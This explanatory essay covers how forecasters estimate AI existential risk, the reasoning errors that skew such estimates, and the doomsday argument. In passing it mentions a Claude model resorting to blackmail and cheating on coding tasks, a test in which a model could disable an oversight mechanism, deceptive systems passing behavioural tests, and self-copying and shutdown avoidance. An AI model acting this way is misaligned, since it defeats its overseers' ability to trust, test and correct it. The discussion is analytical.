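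People with very short timelines have tended instead to overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI systems go from automating programming to superintelligence within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable indicators had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Lifland, who was more worried than the superforecasters, is the forecaster who put the chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

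All of this concerns how fast AI improves. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that AGI forecasters still lack a record of resolved predictions to check their calibration against. They also observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about the risk.

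### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 22 people for a smaller project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31. This time, participants had video calls as well as written discussion.

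The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4's release, not because of anything the sceptics had told them. Lohn used the two starting medians to show how little one can learn from a probability about the evidence behind it.

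Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming doesn't explain it either, because the sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what happens afterwards. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics also thought that AI systems would less often develop goals that might lead to extinction, that killing every human would remain difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger.

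Part of the gap comes from the definition of catastrophe, which required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. A takeover that left billions of people comfortable but powerless would not count. When the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being caused by AI, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the 200-fold gap therefore reflected disagreement about how soon and how severe the harm would be, rather than about whether AI is dangerous.

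The two groups' answers reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct when they arrived, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

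The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer, on average, to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In one of the project's examples, a discovery more than tripled a sceptic's estimate but raised it only from 1% to 3.4%.

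Some forecasters with low estimates still took the risk seriously. One sceptic called a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance.

### The expert panel's current figures

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the same institute runs, has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly since 2025. Its ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave these probabilities that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period:

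| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

These figures are for catastrophe, not extinction. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, might leave more than seven billion alive. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction from all causes was less than a third of the median for catastrophe among experts, and a ninth among superforecasters. The figures also exclude a takeover without mass death.

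The panel's figures give some idea of how news about AI progress should affect estimates of the danger. Suppose the two scenarios were the only possibilities, and someone who accepted these figures raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%. Their overall probability of catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. That is a substantial increase, but far too small to make a sceptic expect doom.

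Forecasters who expected faster progress to be more dangerous mostly argued that society would have less time to adapt. Some doubted that the damage would reach 10% of humanity, because smaller disasters would lead to protective measures first. The panel thinks such disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 70%. Superforecasters had given lower estimates of extinction than experts in 2022, so their higher estimate here makes sense if they expect AI to cause accidents that people can survive and learn from.

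### Beliefs that go with high and low estimates

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

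The people least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried. Only 21% of those surveyed knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

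The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Worrying about AI could also lead people to learn the vocabulary, rather than the reverse. When Field gave participants short passages to read, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, their views barely changed. The sceptics in the 2023 project knew the arguments well after 80 hours of work, yet their final estimate was 0.12%.

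Differences in values don't seem to explain much either. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about what will happen, and only 11% were about what is good or bad. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks the problem of controlling superintelligence can't be solved, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could make the failures of bad ones recoverable.

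Optimists on the podcast tended to say that AI lacks the drives evolution gave animals because people design it. Pessimists expected AI to develop abilities and goals that nobody had designed. Podcast guests are an odd sample, and people don't always state their real reasons, but the 2023 project found much the same disagreement by a very different method.

Forecasts may also depend on where people work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The company researchers may see evidence that outsiders don't, or they may have joined because they already expected AI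 to transform the world.

In the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is more likely because a change of mind among people they trust would mean surprising new evidence had appeared, but it could not rule out that participants were simply deferring to them.

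## How beliefs about catastrophe reinforce themselves

When people change their estimates because their peers changed theirs, a belief can grow stronger without anyone learning anything new about AI. The same can happen when people treat every event as support for what they already think, or when those who disagree leave the discussion. In these ways, a group can end up either too worried about AI or not worried enough.

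### Evidence that counts only one way

In the medical test example, the average of the doctor's two possible posteriors equalled the 20% prior. Yudkowsky gave this rule its name in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). For a hypothesis H and evidence e:

P(H) = P(H | e) × P(e) + P(H | not e) × P(not e)

He illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and described in 1631 how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof that a woman was guilty, but they also took a good life as proof, because they said witches pretend to be virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as further proof. Anyone who followed a single case would hear only one half of each argument, so the trick was hard to notice.

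Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. If it misbehaves in testing, she will raise this to 30%. If it behaves well, she will raise it to 25%, because she will think it must be hiding something. However likely misbehaviour is, her expected estimate after the test is at least 25%, which is higher than the 20% she started with, so she has made the same mistake as the witches' accusers.

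Good behaviour can still be weak evidence. Suppose a dangerous system has a 30% chance of misbehaving in the test and a safe one has a 5% chance. Misbehaviour should then raise her credence from 20% to 60%, while good behaviour should lower it only to 15.6%. This obeys the rule because she has a 10% chance of seeing misbehaviour and a 90% chance of seeing none, so the weighted average of the two credences is still 20%.

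Good behaviour is even weaker evidence of safety if some dangerous systems are good at hiding. Suppose safe systems never misbehave, and her 20% credence in danger is split equally between clumsy systems, which testing eventually exposes, and skilled deceivers, which it never does. Years of good behaviour would rule out the clumsy systems and lower her credence in danger to 11%, but further testing would not lower it any more. Her credence that the system is a skilled deceiver would rise from 10% to 11%, so she can consistently become more suspicious of skilled deception while becoming less worried overall. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, remarked in a podcast interview, AXRP's *10* (2021), that a machine pretending to be something else is a problem whose existence is naturally hard to establish.

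Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could count against. The three run an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They argue that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think this shows little, because developers train a chatbot until it says it is friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

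The coworker's cookies are weak evidence of good intentions, since a poisoner would bring them too. We trust the coworker because we know from long experience of people that poisoners are rare. Nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligent AI, so the analogy leaves the two sides arguing about priors.

Barnett and colleagues make a stronger argument when they ask what the theory rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares cite incidents, such as a Claude model resorting to blackmail and another cheating on coding tasks, as evidence that AI systems have alien drives. If these incidents raise the probability of that view, years without any such incidents would have had to lower it.

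The same mistake can make people too confident that AI is safe. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then gave it a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. A company might reasonably say that such an artificial test reveals little about how its model would normally behave, but then it can't cite the test as reassurance when the model passes.

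### One source counted many times

Suppose someone with a 5% credence in catastrophe reads five alarming reports, each twice as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, the odds rise from 1:19 to 32:19, a probability of 63%. If all five describe the same experiment, only one should count, and the probability rises to 9.5%. Five reassuring reports of equal strength would lower the 5% to 0.16% if independent, but only to 2.6% if they all described the same experiment.

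Reports can share authors and assumptions as well as experiments. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a small, overlapping group of authors from a tight-knit community wrote most of the papers claiming that AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Some of these papers treat the text a model writes while working on a problem as a record of its thoughts. Other researchers dispute this, and if they are right, several apparently separate findings could be wrong for the same reason. Arguments that rely on the same inherited concepts have a similar weakness.

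Reassuring reports from the same company may not be independent of each other. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. If five papers passed that review, their agreement partly reflects the views of the people who approved them.

Even sensible people who listen to one another can reach a false consensus. Suppose a group starts at even odds on whether AI is dangerous. Taking turns, each person privately finds a clue that has a two in three chance of pointing to the right answer, then announces only "worried" or "not worried". If the first two people find worrying clues, they both say "worried". Even if the third finds a reassuring clue, the first two clues outweigh it, so the third person also says "worried". Everyone after that is in the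 same position and says "worried" whatever their own clue is.

In an information cascade, people adopt the conclusions of those before them, whatever their own evidence suggests. A hundred people may agree on the basis of only two clues, which justify a credence of 80%. If people go by their own clue when the evidence is evenly balanced, one group in five will settle on the wrong answer, however many people join it. A cascade can just as easily convince people that there is little danger. If all hundred people had announced their clues instead of their conclusions, the group would almost certainly have got the right answer.

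Grace warns about cascades in *Will AI end everything?*, a 2023 talk to effective altruists. She advises people to form their own guess before combining it with anyone else's, or at least to keep the two separate.

Robins's estimates show why it helps to report an inside view separately from a final estimate. A reader who wants to give him and the superforecasters equal weight should average his inside view of 42.2% with their 0.88%, which gives 21.5%. Using his final estimate of 17.42% instead gives 9.2%, but this counts the superforecasters twice because his final estimate already includes theirs. If Robins had published only his final estimate, readers could not have avoided this error.

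### Who studies the risk

People don't choose careers at random, so a field's average opinion can differ from everyone else's even if its members have learned nothing from their work. Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for worrying about AI. Afterwards, 900 put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 100 put it at 20%, for an average of 2.9%. If 20 of the worried people and 9 of the others become safety researchers, the average in their field will be 14%. If 2 of the worried people and 90 of the others take jobs building AI, the average among the builders will be 1.4%.

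A group's average estimate of the risk also depends on who stays in the group. A safety researcher who stops believing in the danger has a good reason to find other work, and such departures raise the average among the researchers who remain. When worried employees such as Jacob Coxon leave an AI company, the average among their remaining colleagues falls.

The arguments may also be a biased sample. Grace suspects that the people who collected most of the arguments in circulation wanted to explain why AI is risky and were less interested in checking whether it might be safe. She adds that she is probably biased the other way, since she would rather conclude that everything is fine. Her estimate in the talk was about 19%.

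People who think the case for AI risk is absurd rarely spend years writing a careful refutation, while people who find it convincing may work on it full time and prepare an answer to every common objection. They can then win almost every argument with a newcomer, even if the objections are strong when taken together. Suppose ten newcomers each raise a different, independent objection, and each objection still has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 after the reply. One objection lowers a 20% credence in catastrophe only to 17%, which is easy to dismiss, but all ten lower it to 2.6%. A sceptic who answers the arguments for concern one at a time can make the opposite mistake, since ten independent arguments that each keep a likelihood ratio of 1.25 would raise 20% to 70%.

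A one-sided supply of arguments is a good reason to look for missing objections, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Evolution has far more full-time defenders than critics, partly because the evidence for it is so good. Also, not everyone who worries about AI started out looking for danger. Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible and changed his mind within a few years of founding MIRI. After decades of public debate, readers can also find strong arguments on both sides and judge them directly.

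Reputational pressure in academia has often discouraged concern about AI catastrophe. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Machine learning researchers greatly outnumber specialists in catastrophic risk, so this pressure may have kept many good arguments for concern from being developed.

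AI companies have a more obvious reason to find the risk low, since they make money by selling AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Suppose a company's researchers complete five alarming studies and five reassuring ones, all independent and equally strong, and the company publishes four of the reassuring studies and one of the alarming ones. If each study has a likelihood ratio of 2 in one direction or the other, the full set should leave a reader's 20% credence in danger unchanged. A reader who sees only the published studies and doesn't suspect any selection will lower it to 3%.

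AI companies can also profit from talking about danger. An article in Transformer argues that their leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology first. Transformer may have a conflict of interest, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds a great deal of AI safety research. But the article criticises the field that its funder supports, which makes it more credible on this point.

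Researchers' hopes can affect how they interpret experiments. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers recorded their animals' most impressive behavior without asking how often it would have happened by chance. One of them, Herb Terrace, then documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a series of requests for an orange.

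Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the possibility of scheming seriously. Their criticism applies most to staged tests and isolated anecdotes, and less to harmful actions that nobody scripted, such as the intrusions into other organisations' databases that influenced Robins.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

Two people can avoid all these mistakes and still move further apart when they see the same evidence. Suppose both think there is a 20% chance that a company's new AI system is dangerous, and the company then announces that it is safe. They agree about how companies behave:

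| | Chance of the announcement if the system is safe | Chance if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Honest company | 90% | 10% |
| Dishonest company | 50% | 90% |

A dishonest company is more likely to make the announcement when it has something to hide. One person is 90% sure that the company making it is honest, and another is 90% sure that it is dishonest. After the announcement, the trusting person's credence in danger falls to 5%, while the distrustful person's rises to 28%.

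Spee's accusers would have found guilt either way, but these two people would each have moved in the opposite direction if the company had said nothing, the trusting person up to 59% and the distrustful person down to 9%. Asking people how they would have reacted to the opposite news is therefore a good way to tell an honest disagreement from a belief that no evidence could count against.

*Change My View?* (2026) describes a model by Freeborn in which people with different priors can split into factions even though they agree about how their beliefs are connected and how reliable the shared evidence is. More evidence can entrench the split. In the example, an independent audit of the company's honesty might bring the two people closer to agreement, but further announcements from the company would do little to help.

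People can also polarise even when they agree about whom to trust. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) gives an example about economic and immigration policy that applies equally well to AI. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist are unsure whether AI is hard to control and whether institutions will respond badly. They then learn that either both problems are real or neither is.

| | Optimist before | Optimist after | Pessimist before | Pessimist after |
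|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem is real | 37.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |
| AI is hard to control, but institutions respond well | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| AI is easy to control, but institutions respond badly | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Both problems are real | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |

The optimist's credence that AI is hard to control falls from 37.5% to 25%, while the pessimist's rises from 62.5% to 75%. Their views about institutions shift in the same way.

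However, their estimates of doom move in the same direction. If doom requires both problems, the news doubles both estimates, to 25% for the optimist and 75% for the pessimist. If either problem is enough, the news lowers the optimist's estimate from 62.5% to 25% and the pessimist's from 87.5% to 75%. So we can't infer that people are diverging on a conclusion just because they are diverging on every part of the argument for it.

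This kind of polarisation has limits. Danenberg cites a proof by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff that two Bayesians can't change their beliefs in opposite directions on a single question if they agree how probable the evidence is under each possible answer. If evidence keeps arriving, they will eventually agree unless some false theory predicts it exactly as well as the true one.

People may also trust evidence more when its source agrees with them. In the simulations in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), agents who treated everyone's evidence alike always reached a consensus. When they put more trust in evidence from agents with similar beliefs, stable factions could form. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) found that this could happen even when all the evidence was unbiased. These simulations are not observations of AI researchers, but they show that a community can split without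 anyone lying or hiding data. Trusting like-minded sources more is different from searching for confirming evidence, which Karger and colleagues suspected in the 2022 tournament.

### High stakes in closed groups

In extreme cases, people hear almost nothing from anyone who disagrees with them. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025) draws on ten people's accounts of their involvement with small groups connected to the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better. The groups included Leverage Research, which was developing a theory of psychology; Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival; and the Zizians, a loose group linked to six violent deaths.

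Many people at Leverage depended on it for work, housing, therapy and friends. Its teams kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier teams couldn't correct the others. Some members started out using "demons" as a metaphor for how people influence one another's minds, and gradually came to believe the occult had real power.

When someone at Black Lotus objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader would consult several followers and send one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Suppose each follower has a 75% chance of siding with him if he is right and a 25% chance if he is wrong. Agreement from a follower picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 3. If he can choose from four followers, the ratio falls to about 1.5, because he can usually find someone who agrees with him even when he is wrong.

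Belief in an approaching AI catastrophe made some people more vulnerable. Ordinary work can seem pointless to people who expect humanity to die out soon, and those without the skills to help prevent it may attach themselves to any project that promises to do so. One of Brennan's interviewees said that such beliefs make small things seem very big. Most of the interviewees thought that the groups' beliefs had caused the harm and that isolation had made it worse.

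Brennan's ten interviews were about groups that mostly went wrong, so they can't show how common that is. Brennan is also a rationalist and interviewed former partners, which gave unusual access but made detachment harder. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, and that their dysfunction is just more interesting. The central ideas at Leverage and Black Lotus concerned psychology, not AI. At Benton House, another rationalist group, one resident believed that the whole future depended on his getting out of bed, and he used that belief to learn programming and recover from depression.

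Brennan found that groups did better when their work put them in contact with the outside world, for example through writing software or papers for publication. A lack of such contact seems a more useful warning sign than a high p(doom). Rationalists were right about COVID-19 when many other people were still dismissing it, so distance from conventional opinion can sometimes help.

AI companies have some of the same features, including secrecy and a belief that their work has enormous stakes. Employees who think a less responsible rival will build superintelligence if they don't may see slowing down as the dangerous choice. They could then treat a bad test result as a reason to work faster.

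### Deciding in advance what would count

Writing down a forecast before seeing the evidence makes one-way reasoning much easier to catch. The woman with a 20% credence in danger could record that she expects a 10% chance of misbehaviour, and that she will raise her credence to 60% if it happens and lower it to 15.6% if it doesn't. Anyone can check that the two credences, weighted by their probabilities, average to 20%. Summerfield and colleagues also want researchers to use proper control conditions and to state what they would expect if a model were not scheming.

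People who publish estimates can give one number for what they think on their own and another that takes other people's views into account, as Robins did. Readers can ask where each person got their view before treating widespread agreement as confirmation. Brennan suggests checking the argument yourself or talking to an outsider whom nobody in the group introduced to you.

It also helps to name evidence that would lower a high estimate or raise a low one. Someone who expects a skilled deceiver to pass every behavioural test needs evidence other than behavioural tests. Grace mentions that we might understand AI systems' inner workings well enough to tell whether they are tricking us. Suppose one team secretly trained some systems to deceive, and another team examined their inner workings and caught 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest systems. If the method worked equally well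 on systems that had learned to deceive on their own, a clean result would lower the credence that a new system was deceptive from 20% to 1.3%.

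## The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is a way of estimating how many people will ever live from how many have already been born. The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of it, the philosopher John Leslie developed it, and the physicists J. Richard Gott and Holger Nielsen proposed their own versions. It requires no evidence about AI, nuclear weapons or any other danger, yet it can turn a small credence in early extinction into near certainty.

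### From a birth rank to a forecast

About 100 billion people have been born so far, so if people are numbered in order of birth, your number, or birth rank, is about 100 billion. Suppose humanity will either end fairly soon, after 200 billion people have lived, or spread into space and reach a total of 200 trillion. After considering all the known dangers, you give the early end a probability of 10%.

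The next step is the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in your reference class who ever exist. Here the reference class is all humans. If N people ever live, your chance of having any particular birth rank r is

P(r | N) = 1/N, as long as r is no greater than N

Your birth rank is therefore 1,000 times more probable if 200 billion people will ever live than if 200 trillion will. Prior odds of 1:9 for an early end become 1,000:9, which raises its probability from 10% to 99.1%.

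*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) adapts an example from Leslie to show why this seems reasonable. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You choose an urn at random, draw a ball and get number 7. You are 100 times as likely to have chosen the small urn as the large one.

The exact birth rank doesn't matter, provided it is possible in both futures. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) assumes a rank of 60 billion, and his credence in the early end rises from 5% to 98%. The starting credence matters more. Someone who started at 0.1% would finish at 50%.

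The result also depends on which totals we consider. If we give equal probabilities to totals of 200 billion, 2 trillion, 20 trillion and 200 trillion births, the smallest ends up with 90% and the next with 9%. Two trillion would still mean a long future by most standards. The argument is about the number of births, so the time left depends on the birth rate. At today's rate of roughly 130 million a year, the next 100 billion births would take nearly 800 years, and a smaller population could last much longer.

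Leslie drew a milder conclusion than these calculations suggest. In *The end is nigh* (1996), he reports that he was first inclined to put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, and raised this to 40% after considering the dangers in light of the argument. That increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 13, rather than 1,000. He thinks the argument is much weaker if the future is not already determined, which may explain part of the difference.

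### Gott's version

Gott's original method has no explicit prior. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumed only that we are not observing humanity at a special time. If we see something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that we are seeing it in the middle 95% of that life. This middle stretch begins when one fortieth of its life is over and ends when one fortieth remains, so its future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so Gott gave it a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

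The formula has a good record. On the day Gott published it, he listed all 44 plays and musicals running in New York. By 2007, 40 had closed, and all of them had done so within the predicted limits. Of 312 world leaders whose time in office he could check, 295 left within the limits, which is close to the predicted 95%.

This success shows that the formula is reliable across many things of all ages. It can still be a poor guide to a single case we know more about. Gott was 46 when he published, and his formula gave him between 1.2 and 1,806 more years to live. For Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days, it gave between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Constitutional rules and the fates of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days. Gott agrees that such data improve a forecast, but points out that we have none on how long other intelligent species last. He also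 wouldn't use the formula at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin.

In later work, Gott gets the same answers from Bayes' theorem by using a prior in which the probability of a total is inversely proportional to its size. Combined with the 1/N from self-sampling, this gives

P(total is at least x | r) = r/x

For a birth rank of 100 billion, there is a 50% chance that at least 200 billion people will ever live and a 5% chance that at least 2 trillion will. Someone with evidence about humanity's prospects need not start from that prior.

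The result also depends heavily on whether we count years or people. Gott's method gives humanity a 0.05% chance of ending within the next century if we count years. The chance rises to about 11% if we count births, because a century at the present rate would add 13 billion people to the 100 billion already born. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) also counts births and estimates a risk of 0.2% per year, or 18% per century.

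Counting births fits the self-sampling assumption better than counting years, since a random person is more likely to live in a populous century than a sparsely populated one. Leslie (2010) points out in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* that if humans died out soon, roughly 10% of everyone ever born would have been your contemporaries, because so many people are alive now.

### Are you a random human?

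Bostrom defends the self-sampling assumption with a thought experiment about a dungeon. Each of its 100 cells holds one prisoner, and 90 of the cells are blue on the outside while 10 are red. A prisoner who can't see the outside should be 90% confident that their cell is blue. If all the prisoners bet on blue, 90 of them will win, regardless of how they were assigned to their cells.

The doomsday argument needs more than this, because we already know our birth rank, just as a prisoner who steps outside knows the colour of the cell. Bostrom therefore describes another dungeon, in which a machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates 99 more people, in cells 2 to 100, and otherwise it stops. You wake up in one of the cells and think heads and tails equally likely. Then you learn that you are in cell 1. You were certain to be there if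 the coin landed tails but had only a 1% chance if it landed heads, so you should now be about 99% confident of tails. The doomsday argument is the same inference with birth ranks in place of cell numbers.

A common objection is that no random process assigned us our places in history. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a post on the LessWrong forum, adds that until humanity is extinct, nobody can draw a random sample from all the humans who will ever live. Bostrom replies that the assumption that we should reason as if we were a random sample is a rule for forming beliefs under uncertainty, so it doesn't require an actual lottery. Leslie imagines an experiment that gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, even though the people in it may not have been born yet.

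The emerald example shows that we can sensibly compare ourselves with people in the future. But the example fixes the number of future people in advance, while in the doomsday argument that number is unknown.

The forum post also objects that wondering about the doomsday argument is typical of people who live early. People who have spread across the galaxy would have little reason to ask whether humanity will survive its first few thousand years of civilization. If the reference class contains only people who don't yet know the answer, it might be about the same size in both futures. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and the argument would have no force.

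*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) gives an example of how much the reference class matters. God tosses a coin and creates ten humans on heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, you should be 99% sure of heads. If they don't, you should stay at 50%. Your confidence in heads would then depend on how intelligent chimpanzees are, which is odd because you already know you aren't one.

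Simpson thinks having many reference classes is harmless as long as we don't choose one to suit the occasion. For example, few people have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons, so someone who counted only them would predict that humanity will end very soon. But we can always find a recent event to start counting from, because we know only about events that have already happened.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, derive the 1/N in a different way. They consider a woman called Alice, defined by everything she knows about herself, including her birth rank k. Whoever is born at that rank has some tiny probability ε of being exactly like her. They then imagine selecting one person at random from everyone who ever lives, so that

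P(Alice exists and is selected | N) = ε × 1/N, as long as N is at least k

Adding more people after Alice makes her less likely to be selected without making her more likely to exist. Brewer and colleagues say that this only mildly reduces the probability of very large totals, which is true for someone with strong evidence that the future will be long. If your prior for an early end is one in a million, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises it to only 0.1%. But the same ratio raises a 10% prior to 99%, which is hard to call mild.

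They accept that their rule would sometimes mislead people. If Alice learned that she was the last human alive, she would have a reason to think that few people had ever lived, though in practice her knowledge of history would outweigh it. The whole effect comes from the selection step, which the statistician Radford Neal's earlier method leaves out. Under his method, a birth rank of 100 billion shows only that at least 100 billion people will have lived. So the derivation makes the doomsday argument clearer, but anyone who rejects the self-sampling assumption can reject the selection step for the same reasons.

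### Adam and the deer

Bostrom also shows that the self-sampling assumption has very strange consequences. Suppose Adam and Eve are the first two people and know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which normally has a one in 10,000 chance.

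If the deer comes, Adam and Eve will be the only people who ever live. If it doesn't, they will be the first two of perhaps two billion, and a random person would have a one in a billion chance of being either of them. Under the self-sampling assumption, Adam's odds that the deer will come therefore rise from 1:9,999 to about 100,000:1, so he can wait for it without making any effort.

In another version, Adam shuffles a deck of cards, and Eve then resolves to have a child unless the top card is the queen of spades. She can then be almost certain that the top card is the queen, as if she had changed the past.

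Bostrom argues that Adam has no magical powers and that the deer almost certainly wouldn't come if he tried the plan. Adam would be reasoning correctly from what he knows but still be wrong, because he is in the extremely unusual position of being one of the first two people. His resolution is a sign that the deer will come, not a cause, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. Even so, Bostrom calls the results deeply counterintuitive and suggests we may need a narrower version of the assumption, which might no longer support the doomsday argument.

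Olum thinks it would be simpler to conclude that the reasoning is wrong. People could try Adam's plan on a larger scale. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding and damaging the Earth, and humanity commits to colonizing space only if the star explodes. Everyone who accepts the self-sampling assumption should then become confident that the star won't explode.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example that doesn't depend on anyone's plans. A device will destroy humanity if a certain unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and guarantee millions of years of survival if it is odd. The doomsday argument implies that we should be almost certain the digit is even, though it seems obvious that we should give each possibility 50%.

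### Counting the people who might have existed

The best-known reply to the doomsday argument uses a second principle, the self-indication assumption, which is that you should treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If one future contains 1,000 times as many people as another, you are 1,000 times more likely to exist in it, so you should multiply its odds by 1,000 before considering your birth rank.

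This cancels the doomsday argument exactly. Your initial odds on the early end were 1:9. Your existence changes them to 1:9,000, and your birth rank changes them back to 1:9. For any total N, you multiply the prior by N because you exist and by 1/N because of your birth rank, which leaves it unchanged. Adam's odds on the deer likewise return to 1:9,999.

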